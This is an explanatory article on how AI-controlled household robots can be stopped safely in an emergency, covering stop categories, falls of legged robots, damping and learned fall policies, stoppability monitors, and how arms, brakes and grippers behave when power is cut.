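# Safe Shutdown and Emergency Stops for AI-Controlled Robots in the Home

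## Why is it hard to switch off a home robot safely?

A home robot moves around a home and does physical work, such as carrying laundry or clearing a table. Safe shutdown is the part of its design meant to stop it when something goes wrong, without the stop itself hurting anyone. Most household appliances, such as vacuum cleaners, are harmless without power, but a robot that walks and lifts needs power to stay upright and hold up its load. Cutting the power can make it fall or drop the load on someone.

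Suppose a robot is carrying a pot of boiling water from the stove to the sink when its main computer freezes. A small child is sitting on the floor a metre ahead, just beside the robot's path. What should the robot do?

If the motors keep carrying out their last command, a robot moving at walking pace (1.4 metres per second) reaches the child in about 0.7 seconds. If something cuts the power, the robot goes limp, and a pot dropped from waist height hits the floor in under half a second, too fast for a parent across the room to intervene. Standing still and holding the pot level would be much safer, but a computer other than the frozen one would have to keep the robot balanced. The safest outcome would be for the robot to set the pot on the counter, well back from the edge, but that takes vision and planning, which it has just lost. Much of the difficulty of safe shutdown is that safer outcomes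 require more of the robot to still be working.

### The terms

A safe state is a condition that the robot can reach and stay in with acceptably low risk to people, given what it is doing at the time. Standing motionless is a safe state for a robot with empty hands in the middle of a room, but it may not be for the same robot halfway down a staircase. Designers therefore cannot build in one safe state for every situation.

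A system is fail-safe if it is designed so that a fault leads to a safe state. On many industrial robot arms, for example, a spring holds the brake shut unless an electric current opens it. If the current fails for any reason, the brake closes without a computer having to detect the fault.

Stops also differ in who or what triggers them. A person triggers an emergency stop by hand, usually with a button, while the robot's own safety system triggers a protective stop. For example, the SeeLight S1, a wheeled two-armed household robot from the Chinese startup GigaAI, has sensors that should trigger a protective stop the instant it touches a child or a pet, according to Fast Company's *China is deploying the first home cleaning humanoid robot butlers*. In the kitchen scene, the parent has no time to reach a button, so only a protective stop could help, and the frozen computer cannot trigger it.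 Designers therefore often add a safety controller, a separate, simple and tested computer that can override the main one.

A lockdown is a more drastic stop, after which the robot will not move until someone with authority clears it. It may also cut the robot's network connection. A lockdown suits cases where the robot itself is suspect, such as after signs of tampering, but it is a poor response to a brief sensor glitch.

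### Three ways to stop the same arm

The international standard IEC 60204-1 sorts stops for industrial machinery into three categories by what happens to the power. To see how they differ, suppose a robot arm is swinging a pot sideways at half a metre per second.

A category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the motors, so a robot arm carrying a pot of water can no longer use them to move or slow down. If the arm has spring brakes, they clamp shut and stop it abruptly, but the water keeps moving. If it has no brakes, the arm coasts, then sinks under the weight of the pot.

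In a category 1 stop, the motors bring the arm to a controlled halt before the power goes off. If the halt takes a quarter of a second, the pot travels about six more centimetres and much less water slops over the rim. The arm then has no power, so what happens next depends on the brakes again.

A category 2 stop begins with the same controlled halt, but the power stays on, so the motors keep holding the pot level in mid-air.

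A category 2 stop relies most on parts that may have failed, although on this description it seems the obvious choice for a kitchen. Category 0 needs little more than a switch that opens. It works however badly the software has failed, and afterwards the arm cannot drive itself anywhere. Category 1 needs a working controller and working motors for another quarter of a second. Category 2 needs them indefinitely, and because it leaves the arm powered, the fault that caused the stop may still move it. If the fault is in the motor electronics, a category 2 stop may not be available at all. Choosing a category therefore means weighing the danger left by an unpowered arm against the danger of trusting parts that may be broken.

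### Why cutting the power works in a factory

Factories have mostly been able to stop robots safely by cutting the power. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts the number of industrial robots in use at around 5 million, most of which do one repetitive job. Most industrial robots work behind cages, away from people, according to a press release from the robotics company Embodied AI (2026). Trained staff know the hazards and the procedure, and a red button cuts the power. If the arm then drops a car door, the door lands on an empty floor. The arm does not topple, because bolts hold it down. Somebody qualified finds the fault and restarts the line. The stop may cost a lot of money, but it rarely puts anyone in danger.

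Collaborative robots are an exception to the fence because they share space with workers. *Global shipments of robots that support industry will reach 680,000 units* (2024), a news item from the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), defines them as sharing that space within "a defined collaborative workspace", which means somebody has marked out the area in advance and decided what may happen there.

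A home has almost none of these supports. Without a fence, the robot may fall on someone or drop what it is carrying on them. The Robot Report, writing about an earlier household prototype, contrasted trained personnel in a warehouse with consumers, children and pets at home. Training makes stopping safer because workers learn to stay clear of a halted machine. A toddler may well grab the robot's leg, and pets can't follow safety instructions.

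Children also cause faults. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* describes what Jim Fan, director of robotics at the chip company Nvidia, calls the "blind gymnast" problem: a robot that has learned a movement in simulation performs it well until an unexpected kerb, wall or small child gets in the way, and then it falls. The article also says that a machine strong enough for hard physical work is probably a danger to people near it.

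It is also harder to stop a robot safely in a home than in a factory. Embodied AI put its factory humanoid on wheels because factory floors are flat and wheels are more stable than legs. Houses have stairs, rugs and narrow doorways, and a heavy robot that shuts down in a doorway can block the way out. A legged robot has hardly anywhere safe to stop on a staircase, since cutting its power may make it fall.

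A home robot is hardest to switch off safely when someone depends on it. If a factory robot stops partway through a weld, the unfinished work is tolerable. If a home robot is helping a frail man from his bed to the toilet, stopping halfway may be worse than carrying on slowly. Factory emergency stops also rely on a competent person arriving within minutes, but in a flat at night the man may be alone.

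Brakes and separate safety controllers are as useful on home robots as they are in factories. But the factory assumption that a machine is safe once its power is off does not hold in the home. Research on this difference is fairly new. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety, fewer covered cybersecurity and standards, and the key safety standards lagged behind the technology.

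### Which robots are reaching homes

The problem is becoming more urgent because the number of humanoids, robots with roughly a human shape, is growing fast. Rachman and colleagues give a figure of about 2,500 shipped in 2024 and a projection of around 82,000 for 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives a lower projection of more than 50,000 for 2026, with just over 22,000 shipped in the first half of the year. Even the lower projection would be about twenty times the 2024 total.

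However, very few of these machines do housework. According to Counterpoint Research, more than 60 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, data production and research. Guidance and other services took roughly 19 percent, manufacturing 13 percent and warehouses 5 percent. That leaves about 3 percent at most for everything else, including homes, though some household robots may be in the other categories. Exame's *A China criou um robô de 4 metros que levanta meia tonelada* (2026) reports similar figures from the research firm IDC, with nearly 25,000 humanoids in the same half-year, 69 percent of them for research and education, shows and government data-collection centres.

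The best-documented humanoid meant for housework is NEO, from the American company 1X. The specifications in 1X's *NEO* are worth setting out, because they fix what a stop has to cope with:

| Property | NEO |
|---|---|
| Height | 1.68 m |
| Weight | 30 kg |
| Maximum lift | 70 kg |
| Carrying load | 25 kg |
| Load per arm | 8 kg |
| Walking speed | 1.4 m/s |
| Maximum running speed | 6.2 m/s |
| Maximum hand speed | 8.0 m/s |
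| Battery | 842 Wh, about 4 hours |

1X's NEO robot weighs about as much as a nine-year-old child, but it can lift as much as an adult weighs and easily carry a full pot with one arm. 1X has clearly designed it for contact with people. Its body is soft, its joints have no gaps that could pinch a finger, and cable-like tendons move its limbs, which keeps the limbs light. 1X also reports a score below 250 on the Head Injury Criterion, a crash-test measure of how hard a blow shakes the head. These features make a collision milder, but they do much less to protect people from spilled boiling water.

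One of them complicates stopping. NEO's joints are highly backdrivable, meaning that an outside push moves them easily, which is useful if the arm is pressing against a person. But gravity can move them too, so an arm like this sinks when it loses power unless brakes or something else hold it up. That makes a category 0 stop a bad idea when NEO is holding a full pot.

NEO's autonomy is limited so far. A learned policy, a neural network that turns camera images, instructions and joint readings into movements, handles basic tasks. For unfamiliar tasks, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee guides the robot remotely. According to the Czech technology site SMARTmania, cooking is blocked entirely at first, so NEO should not be handling boiling pots in early owners' homes. In one of the first press trials, a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled NEO throughout, yet it took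 over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. Merritt (2026), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, also reports that it sometimes falls over. The remote employee offers little protection if a fault occurs during ordinary autonomous work, because owners schedule the sessions in advance and normally nobody is connected at other times.

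1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) reports that the robot's onboard computer runs "safety-critical functions" as well as perception and reasoning. The robot may also have a separate safety controller, but any safety function that exists only on the main computer stops working if that computer freezes.

Customers had apparently not received any NEO robots by 3 November 2026. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) announced that 1X was opening orders in October 2025 at $20,000, with first deliveries promised for 2026. In April 2026 the robots leaving the factory were going first to 1X's own staff, for testing in their homes. On 3 November, *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) still called NEO "upcoming" and described deliveries as a promise for that year.

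Other makers are at a similar stage or behind. GigaAI planned to put its first 100 SeeLight S1 units in employees' homes, followed by free placements in Wuhan in the first half of 2027. Tesla now aims to deliver its Optimus humanoid to customers in late 2027, according to Lambert's *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (2026). Some robots already visit homes to clean. Tau Robotics charges $60 an hour and brings a humanoid along, while the Chinese company X Square Robot has sent cleaning robots into homes with human workers. One company, PrimeBOT, has delivered in quantity. It began handing personal robots to buyers in seven Chinese cities on 1 October 2026 and built its 10,000th in November, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. The robots start at about $3,000, and it is unclear whether they are strong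 enough to do chores or to hurt someone.

These robots will probably need to stop often. X Square Robot's newest model completed 55.1 percent of 312 tasks for which it had no specific training, according to Exame's *IA para robôs chineses acerta pouco mais da metade das tarefas inéditas* (2026). Most failures are harmless, such as putting a sock in the wrong drawer. But Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot that acts as intended 99 percent of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day still makes 100 mistakes a day. If one in a thousand of those mistakes were dangerous, a household would face a dangerous one roughly every ten days.

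### From fault to restart

A stop of any category requires the same sequence of steps: detecting the fault, deciding on a response, carrying it out, staying safe afterwards, and restarting. A failure at any step can make the stop unsafe, even if the other steps work.

The early links share a limited amount of time. If the robot in the kitchen can slow down by 2 metres per second every second without spilling or stumbling, it needs about half a metre to halt from walking pace. If the safety controller takes 0.2 seconds to detect the freeze and pick a response, the robot travels 28 centimetres before it starts braking, and it stops short of the child. If the controller takes half a second, the robot ends up level with the child or slightly past, with the pot overhead. A quick decision is also poorly informed, since the controller may not know that there is a pot, let alone a child.

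How a robot can respond to a fault depends on which parts still work. A frozen computer doesn't damage the motors, so the robot can still make a controlled stop if something else can keep it upright. With a dead battery, it has only its springs and brakes to rely on.

A stopped robot may have to stay safe for hours, not only for the first few seconds. NEO's battery and running time imply an average draw of about 210 watts, so a robot that needs power to stand holding a pot can do so for only a few hours. That delay makes a pot of hot water less dangerous because the water cools, but it would not help a person whom the robot was holding up.

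A stopped robot is hard to restart safely because the rebooted computer may have an outdated picture of the room or resume its old command, and a child who was nearby has probably moved. A person or an automated system has to check the room before the robot moves again. People may clear the stop without looking if it only takes a tap on a phone, but if only the manufacturer can clear it, the robot may be stuck in the hall all weekend.

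## What should a robot do if cutting its power makes it fall?

A two-legged robot stays upright as a person does, by constantly correcting its balance. Its knees are usually slightly bent, so its motors hold up its weight even when it stands still, and most of that weight is high above two small feet. Suppose its centre of mass is 84 centimetres above the floor and 12 centimetres behind its toes. A forward lean of about eight degrees then takes the centre of mass past the toes, and the robot falls unless it steps forward. Without power, its knees fold and it can't take that step.

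The safe state of a walking robot is standing upright under active control, which it can do only while its sensors, balancing software and motors keep working. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens, 2026) uses the term "fail-passive gap" for the mismatch between this requirement and the factory assumption that cutting power makes a machine safe.

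Instead of going limp, a robot could stand still, sit down, let its joints sink slowly or fall in a controlled way. Its maker could also put it on wheels. These alternatives are worth more trouble if an ordinary fall would do more harm.

### How hard a falling robot lands

The simplest model of a fall is a stiff rod that tips over about its lower end, like a felled tree. Take a rod of length L and mass m. Between upright and flat, its centre of mass drops by L/2, which releases an energy of mgL/2, where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²). All of that energy goes into rotation. A rod turning about its end at angular speed ω has an energy of mL²ω²/6, so ω² = 3g/L at the moment it hits the floor. The head is a distance L from the pivot and therefore lands at

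v = ωL = √(3gL)

The head of a robot as tall as NEO, 1.68 metres, would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second (25 km/h), as fast as an object dropped from 2.5 metres. Mass cancels out of the calculation, so making the robot lighter would not slow its head.

A lighter robot releases less energy when it falls. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts the weight of full-scale humanoids at 30 to 80 kg. If the centre of mass drops 84 centimetres, a 30 kg robot releases about 250 joules (30 × 9.81 × 0.84) and an 80 kg robot about 660. Digit 5, a warehouse humanoid from Agility Robotics, is heavier still, at 128.8 kg and 180 centimetres tall (InfoCity, *Представлен Digit 5*, 2026). At that weight and height, a fall would release over 1,100 joules.

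The fall is also quick. A stiff rod that starts from a lean of five degrees reaches the floor in about 1.2 seconds. An adult who is watching might step back in that time, but a toddler probably wouldn't.

Real falls are more complicated than this because knees buckle, arms catch on furniture, and a walking robot adds its forward speed. There is little evidence yet on how often people get hurt. In a report in the business newspaper Mint, humanoid makers said they knew of no serious injuries or deaths caused by the robots, but a safety engineer warned that a humanoid that loses power can "fall over and crush you". *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorts 126 recorded events between people and humanoids into twelve kinds. The most common kind, with 18 events, was a robot falling onto a person. Another six events were mishaps during a stop or restart.

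### Standing still and sitting down

If the robot can still balance, the obvious response is to stop walking and stand. Suppose its toes are 12 centimetres in front of its centre of mass, which is 84 centimetres up. If it doesn't take another step, it can brake at no more than g × 12/84, or about 1.4 m/s², before its body pitches over its toes. At that rate, it needs a full second and 70 centimetres to stop from a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second. The robot with the pot of boiling water braked at 2 m/s², so it would have had to put a foot well forward as it braked.

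Ding and colleagues measured stopping times of 0.3 to 1.0 seconds on a Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid used in most of the research in this area. The time depends on where the robot is in its stride. It can slow quickly with both feet down, but if one foot is in the air, it has to finish the step first. The researchers also warn that stopping too abruptly can cause a fall, so a faster stop isn't necessarily safer.

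They then cut the robot's wireless link to its safety controller in four ways, three times each. In all twelve trials the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. That is encouraging, but twelve trials can't rule out a fairly high failure rate. If one stop in five ended in a fall, all twelve would still succeed about 7 percent of the time. The robot was also working in a cell of 3 by 1.5 metres and carrying nothing heavier than a one-inch cube.

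Because the motors stay on, this sort of halt looks like a category 2 stop, although Ding and colleagues tentatively compare it to category 1. It doesn't help if the balancing itself is faulty, and it can also fail in less obvious ways. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that an earlier Digit fell when it lost contact with an external safety controller.

A robot that sits or kneels before it loses power has less far to fall. Lowering its centre of mass from 84 to 40 centimetres more than halves the energy of the fall. Agility's Digit 5 does something similar when people come near. According to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, it moves out of the way or stands still if it detects someone at a distance, and it can fold its legs and sit if the person comes very close. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot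 That Flinches in Fear*, describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner. Agility's technology chief said the response depends on the kind of human presence the robot detects.

The advantage for a household is that the robot sits down before anything has failed, while it can still balance. But sitting down takes time, needs working legs and puts a heavy machine at the height of a small child. Agility also built Digit 5 for warehouses and factories, and customers get early access only in the first half of 2027, so there is no record yet of how well it works around people who aren't Agility's own staff. The company says humanoids will be used in industry before they reach homes, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026).

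A sitting robot may also fall when its power is cut. The *Shutdown Guide* for the X2, a humanoid from the Chinese company AgiBot, calls for seating the robot on a stool or platform 35 to 40 centimetres high, with its back against a support, and having a person hold the handle on its back while the motors go slack. A seat alone therefore doesn't make it safe to cut the X2's power.

### Letting the joints sink

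Many legged robots have a damping mode, in which each motor resists movement in proportion to its speed, like the closer on a heavy door. The joints don't hold a position, so the robot sinks slowly under its own weight. In zero-torque mode, the motors exert no force and the robot goes limp.

For a routine shutdown of the X2, AgiBot recommends damping first and zero torque second, after one or two people have lowered the robot to the floor or it has sat down. In an emergency, the company tells operators to switch straight to zero torque. The fastest stop is therefore the one most likely to drop the robot. This may be acceptable in a laboratory with two trained people nearby, but a parent alone in a kitchen would have to choose between stopping the robot and getting ready to catch it.

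The RBQ, a four-legged robot from the Korean company Rainbow Robotics, has a gentler emergency stop. The red button on its back puts all the joints into high damping, and the robot may settle to the floor. A separate emergency button in the app cuts power to every motor. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* warns that the legs do not lock after the power goes off, so the robot can still slide or roll on stairs, slopes or slippery floors. It also tells users to allow up to about a metre for the robot to stop on flat ground, and more on slopes.

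Damping suits a four-legged robot because its feet surround its centre of mass and it sinks roughly straight down. A two-legged robot is more likely to topple. Damping the knees and hips slows the folding of the legs but can't stop the whole body from rotating about the feet. When Meng and colleagues compared strategies in simulated falls of a G1, damping gave an average peak contact force of 3,138 newtons, almost the same as holding a stiff standing pose (3,132). Continuing the walking motion gave a higher force (4,036). Damping did put less strain on the joints, but that protects the robot, not a person it falls on.

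### Falling on purpose

A robot that can't avoid falling may still be able to control how it lands. Neura Robotics, a German company, says that its 80 kg 4NE1 first tries to recover its balance after a fault such as an unresponsive knee. If that fails, it collapses onto itself "like an imploding building", in the words of the Mint report. This should be safer than toppling over. The energy is not much smaller, because the mass still drops most of the way, but the robot lands roughly where it stood and its head does not swing down on someone 1.5 metres away. However, this is the founder's description of a design, and tests are needed to show whether a robot with a failed knee can collapse so neatly.

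SafeFall, a system by Meng and colleagues, is one of the better-tested attempts to teach a robot to fall well. A small neural network uses the robot's tilt and joint movements to predict when a fall has become unavoidable. They trained it on simulated runs in which slips, trips, pushes, delays and sensor errors made the robot fall. It gave warning 0.41 seconds before impact, when a stiff rod as tall as NEO would already be leaning by nearly 30 degrees. A learned policy then controls the joints to try to make the robot land well.

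In over 5,000 simulated falls, this method cut the average peak contact force to 1,279 newtons, about 60 percent less than with damping. On a real G1, Meng and colleagues measured the impulse of the impact (the force added up over its duration) and found it 22.1 percent lower than with damping, a far smaller improvement than the simulated forces might suggest.

The first problem with putting such a system in a home is false alarms. The predictor wrongly flagged only 0.06 percent of stable states, but it checks 50 times a second. If those errors were spread evenly over ordinary walking, the robot would drop to the floor needlessly about every half minute. The errors probably cluster in near-falls, which made up much of the test data, and the real robot raised no false alarms when researchers pushed it gently. Even so, a home robot would need a rate well below 0.06 percent.

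The second problem is that the policy is designed to protect the robot. During training, Meng and colleagues penalised impacts on the head and hands 2,000 times as heavily as impacts on the torso, thighs and elbows, because the head and hands are expensive and fragile. The robot learned to twist at the waist and brace itself with its elbows. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has the same aim and explains that a break in any single part means repairs, lost working time and money. Neither paper's aim includes protecting a child on the floor. A designer could add a penalty for falling towards people, but SafeFall senses only the robot's own body, so it could not detect where they are.

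Padding still works after a total loss of power because it doesn't rely on a computer or on predicting the fall. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) covered a 42 kg humanoid in a material that is soft in normal use and stiffens on impact. When they pushed the robot over, the peak pressure on the floor was 71.6 megapascals with the padding and 122.8 without it. When the robot's arm struck a punching bag, the padding reduced the peak pressure from 19.4 to 8.0 megapascals. The padded robot survived more than thirty falls, including some caused by power loss, while an unpadded one broke after one or two.

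Pressure on a floor doesn't measure injury, and a padded robot falls with the same energy as an unpadded one. In the material tests, the researchers dropped a 5 kg weight from one metre, which released about 49 joules, a fifth of what a 30 kg robot releases in a fall. I expect padding to turn some serious injuries into bruises, but not to make it acceptable for a robot to fall on someone.

### A base that cannot easily fall

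Putting a robot on wheels avoids most of the problem. The Californian company Dexmate puts the battery and electronics of its robots in a wheeled base, which keeps the centre of mass low, and its co-founder told reporters that the robot "will not fall."

Suppose the wheeled base reaches 25 centimetres from its middle in every direction and the robot's centre of mass is 40 centimetres above the floor. The robot then has to tilt about 32 degrees before it tips over, compared with eight for the standing humanoid, and it can brake at 6 m/s² without tipping. Cutting its power is much closer to the factory case, because brakes on the wheels keep the base where it is.

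A wheeled robot can still fall over in a home. Holding something heavy in a long, outstretched arm raises its centre of mass and moves it outwards, and a wheel can drop off the top step of a staircase. The arm also has all the usual problems of an arm that loses power. But these risks are much easier to manage than those of a body that needs constant balancing. The main drawback is that wheels can't climb stairs and struggle with high thresholds and cluttered floors. For a household that lives on one level, legs don't seem to offer enough to justify the risk, and GigaAI's SeeLight S1 already uses wheels.

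### Can the robot still stop from here?

Even a good stopping routine for a legged robot works better from some positions than others. The robot can stop easily with both feet down and its arms at its sides, but if it is bent over a table with one arm under a shelf, it may hit something as it straightens up. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to detect, while the robot works, whether it can stop safely.

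They start with a fixed stopping routine that drives the robot to a single end pose, upright with both feet on the ground and the arms in a set position. For any state x that the robot might be in, they define

V(x) = the probability that the routine, triggered in state x, reaches the end pose within a time limit, with no failure on the way

A failure is a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint pushed past its limit. The robot must reach the end pose without a failure, so one that knocks someone over and then stands still has not stopped safely. The robot is safely stoppable in state x if V(x) is at or above a chosen threshold. Stoppability depends on the routine as well as the robot, so a better routine makes the same hardware safely stoppable in more states.

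Nobody can calculate V(x) exactly for a robot with 29 joints, so Sun and colleagues estimated it from examples. Collecting these on a real robot would be slow and expensive, because somebody would have to bring the robot to each mid-movement state repeatedly, and failed stops break things. Instead, the team recorded the robot's states during a task, loaded them into a simulator, triggered the stopping routine from each one and noted whether it succeeded. Each simulated stop only succeeds or fails, but a network trained on enough of these results learns to output roughly the probability of success, because that minimises its average error.

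A robot can easily stop at most moments in a well-run task, and the network learns little from seeing thousands of them. The researchers therefore trained a rough monitor on three runs, found the kinds of states where it made its largest errors, and sampled new runs more densely around those states than elsewhere. After 17 more rounds, they had 7,339 labelled states from 54 runs, and the monitor caught 87.9 percent of the states from which the robot could not stop safely. With even sampling from the same 54 runs, the monitor needed 12,564 states to catch 89.2 percent. With about 7,200 evenly sampled states, it caught only 78.3 percent.

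The task was to pick up an object from a conveyor cart, carry it to another spot and put it down. By changing the threshold, Sun and colleagues could make the monitor more or less cautious. In simulation, it had these operating points:

| Unstoppable states caught | Stoppable states passed |
|---|---|
| 99.4% | 62.1% |
| 98.4% | 78.6% |
| 96.5% | 88.3% |
| 94.1% | 93.6% |
| 89.1% | 96.8% |
| 81.5% | 98.9% |

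Catching 99.4 percent of unstoppable states instead of about 94 percent means raising false alarms in nearly four out of ten states from which the robot could have stopped safely. Sun and colleagues argue that catching over 99 percent satisfies an industrial safety level, but meeting that level doesn't show that people could live with so many false alarms.

It is also unclear what the robot should do when the alarm goes off. The proposed response is to trigger the stop automatically, before the robot enters a state from which it can no longer stop. This works if the warning comes early enough, but if the robot is already in such a state, triggering the stop is by definition likely to cause the failure that the monitor predicts.

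In most of the unstoppable states, the robot's upper body would have hit something, but the robot would not have fallen. Its legs were standing still, and the collision would have happened as the routine moved the arms to their end position, because the routine takes no account of the surroundings. This is why the alarms came mostly while the robot was picking up and putting down the object, and seldom while it was walking. In such a case it may be better to finish withdrawing the arm and stop half a second later. A routine that left the arms where they were might prevent many of these failures, though that would be a bad idea if the arm itself were the problem.

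On the physical G1, the monitor caught 94.1 percent of unstoppable states and passed 70.0 percent of stoppable ones, over five runs not used in training. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, although the states came from a real robot, the labels appear to have come from simulated stops. The test therefore measures how well the monitor agrees with the simulator on realistic inputs, not how often the real robot would have failed. Five runs of one task are also a small sample, even if each contains many states, because neighbouring states are nearly identical.

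Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) took the idea further in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* by training the stopping routine itself and adding two estimators of whether it will work. The robot attempts the stop only if both estimators have agreed that it will work at each of the last five time steps, a tenth of a second in all. Otherwise it goes into damping mode and sinks or falls. In simulation, the routine succeeded from 96.4 percent of 179,650 states taken from recordings of human movement that were not used in training. It succeeded more than 94 percent of the time below 2 metres per second, but was much less reliable between 2 and 3. NEO's walking pace is well below 2 metres per second, but its top running speed is 6.2.

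The two estimators approved only 31 of 797 stops that were going to fail, but they also rejected 1,491 that would have succeeded. In that test, a robot that always tried to stop would have fallen in about 5 percent of cases, while one that followed the estimators would have failed to stay up in about 14 percent, nearly always by going into damping. Using the estimators is worthwhile only if a damped collapse is much gentler than a failed stop, and the forces Meng and colleagues reported suggest that it often isn't. Long and colleagues say that their damping fallback is deliberately simple and that a better fall policy could replace it. Developing that policy seems to be most of the work of adapting the method to a home robot.

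They also tried the routine on a real G1 at moments when their estimators predicted trouble. In the hardest of these movements, 28 of 30 attempts to stop failed, close to the simulator's prediction of 30. So the estimators can identify at least some of the moments when stopping nearly always fails.

### Carpets, stairs and clutter

None of these experiments took place in a home, and the closest test of a different floor had discouraging results. When Sun and colleagues raised the friction in their simulator, the share of unstoppable states that the monitor caught dropped from 88.8 to 74.7 percent. The stops also failed more often, because the feet stuck to the floor and the body tipped over the edge of the foot. With normal friction, the feet slide slightly, which uses up some of the robot's momentum. Lower friction did less harm, and the monitor still caught 86.5 percent of unstoppable states.

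A rubber mat or high-grip carpet could plausibly have the same effect. Carpet is also soft, so the foot sinks in and tilts, and a loose rug may hold for a moment and then slide. A robot crosses several such surfaces between the kitchen and the bedroom. A maker could train the monitor on a wider range of floors or have the robot estimate its grip as it walks, but either way the robot would have to be more cautious where it was unsure, which would cause more false stops.

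Stairs are worse, because Sun and colleagues' routine finishes with both feet firmly on the ground, and a robot halfway through a step may have no room to put its feet side by side. SafeFall doesn't solve this either. Meng and colleagues say it works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground. The most promising results are in *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids*, by Azulay, Xu and colleagues (2026), who gave a G1 a depth camera and trained it to soften its falls and get up again on uneven ground. In simulation, it ended up standing stably after 90.5 percent of falls, compared with 71.2 percent for a version without the camera.

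The tests on real stairs included only five trials per type of push, and the robot had no faults. A robot that fell because of a fault should probably stay down until someone has looked at it. For now, the safest policy may be to keep legged robots from climbing stairs while anyone is below.

Clutter is a different problem for Sun and colleagues' monitor, which they trained for one known task in one known space, with three fixed cameras tracking the robot's position. Since most of the failures were collisions, much of what the monitor learned must have been where the obstacles were. That information becomes outdated if someone moves a chair, and it never included a dog walking past. Long and colleagues' estimators avoid this problem by using only the robot's own tilt and joint readings, excluding the arms because their positions proved misleading in unfamiliar movements. These estimators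 should therefore work much better in a new room. But they predict only whether the robot will stay on its feet, so they would rate a stop as safe even if it swung an elbow into a child's face.

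## What should a robot do if it is holding, touching or lifting something when it must stop?

A robot that stays upright when it stops can still hurt someone with its arms. It may be holding a knife, pressing on somebody's shoulder or supporting half of a person's weight. How the arms behave after the stop depends heavily on their brakes, gears and grippers.

### What an arm does when the power goes

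Spring brakes lock an arm when its power fails. The Franka Research 3, a seven-jointed research arm, uses locking bolts instead. Franka Robotics' *Hardware Manual Franka Research 3* warns that the arm sinks a few centimetres as the bolts lock. This hardly matters if the arm is holding a pot in mid-air, but if someone's hand is on the worktop just below the gripper, the arm comes down on it and then locks.

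Brakes can also fail. Arms from Universal Robots, a maker of collaborative robots, check that the brakes have engaged before switching off the motors. If the check fails, the motors stay on and hold the arm still until an operator powers it down in a controlled way, according to Universal Robots' *Safe Brake System*.

A robot arm without brakes falls when it loses power. Kinova warns that its Gen3 lite arm will do this, although mechanisms in the joints slow the descent. This softens the impact, but the arm's weight still comes to rest on anyone underneath. Suppose a 4 kg arm is stretched out horizontally, holding a 2 kg pot. The shoulder supports half the arm's weight, so a person under the hand bears the other half plus the pot. That is equivalent to 4 kg, or about 39 newtons, which an adult can push away but a baby can't.

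Some arms combine the two designs. The *User Manual* for the Meca500, a small industrial arm, says that when the arm loses power, the three joints with brakes lock, while the wrist joints move freely so that they are less likely to pin someone. The tool may then sink slowly, which could injure someone, depending on the tool. A free wrist therefore suits a robot holding a sponge but not one holding a knife.

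Stretch, a wheeled robot from Hello Robot, has an arm that slides up and down a mast. The company's *Quick Start Guide* recommends clamping the mast below the shoulder before switching the robot off, so that the arm doesn't drop. That works for a routine shutdown but not for an emergency, when nobody has time to fit a clamp.

Whether the load falls also depends on the gripper. A suction cup lets go once its pump stops and the vacuum leaks away, while a gripper with a screw drive usually stays shut. On the Franka arm, the owner can choose whether an emergency stop cuts the gripper's power. If an electric gripper needs power to hold on, cutting it may cause the robot to drop a pot of boiling water.

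### Going limp without falling

An arm can also go limp while its motors are running. In gravity compensation, the motors exert just enough torque to hold up the arm's own weight. In its simplest form, the rule is

τ = g(q)

where q stands for the joint angles, g(q) is the calculated torque needed to hold the arm up in that position, and τ is the torque from the motors. The rule contains no target position, so the arm floats and stays roughly where someone pushes it. This works best with back-drivable joints, because stiff gears resist a push even if the motor doesn't.

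The calculation has to include the weight of whatever the hand is holding. If the robot is holding a 2 kg pot but the software is set for an empty hand, the arm sinks as if someone were pulling it down with 20 newtons. If the software accounts for the pot and the pot slips out, the arm rises with the same force. In its warning about unexpected arm movements, Franka Robotics tells users to set the load's mass correctly. DE3-ROB1 CHESS's *Franka Arm*, the notes from a student project, reports that compensation may work poorly if someone adds or removes the hand without updating the settings. A home robot picks up something different every few minutes, so it would need to weigh each object as it lifted it.

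Gravity compensation is the gentlest of these options for a person in contact with the arm, because the motors carry the arm's weight while letting the person push it away. Locked brakes hold the arm against the person, and an unpowered back-drivable arm gives way to a push but rests its weight on them. However, gravity compensation needs working motors, joint sensors and a computer.

### A blow and a squeeze

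Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2008), in *Collision Detection and Reaction*, report that a hard blow from a robot to the head lasts only about 4 to 10 milliseconds. The motors can't reverse in that time, so even perfect collision detection wouldn't soften the blow, but slower movement, a lighter arm or padding would.

The blow is worse if the head is against a wall. A free head moves away, but a trapped one can't, so all the arm's energy goes into compressing tissue and bone. Let M be the effective mass behind the blow, v its speed and K the stiffness of the body part, treated as a spring. At the greatest compression x, ½Mv² = ½Kx², so the peak force is

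F = Kx = v√(KM)

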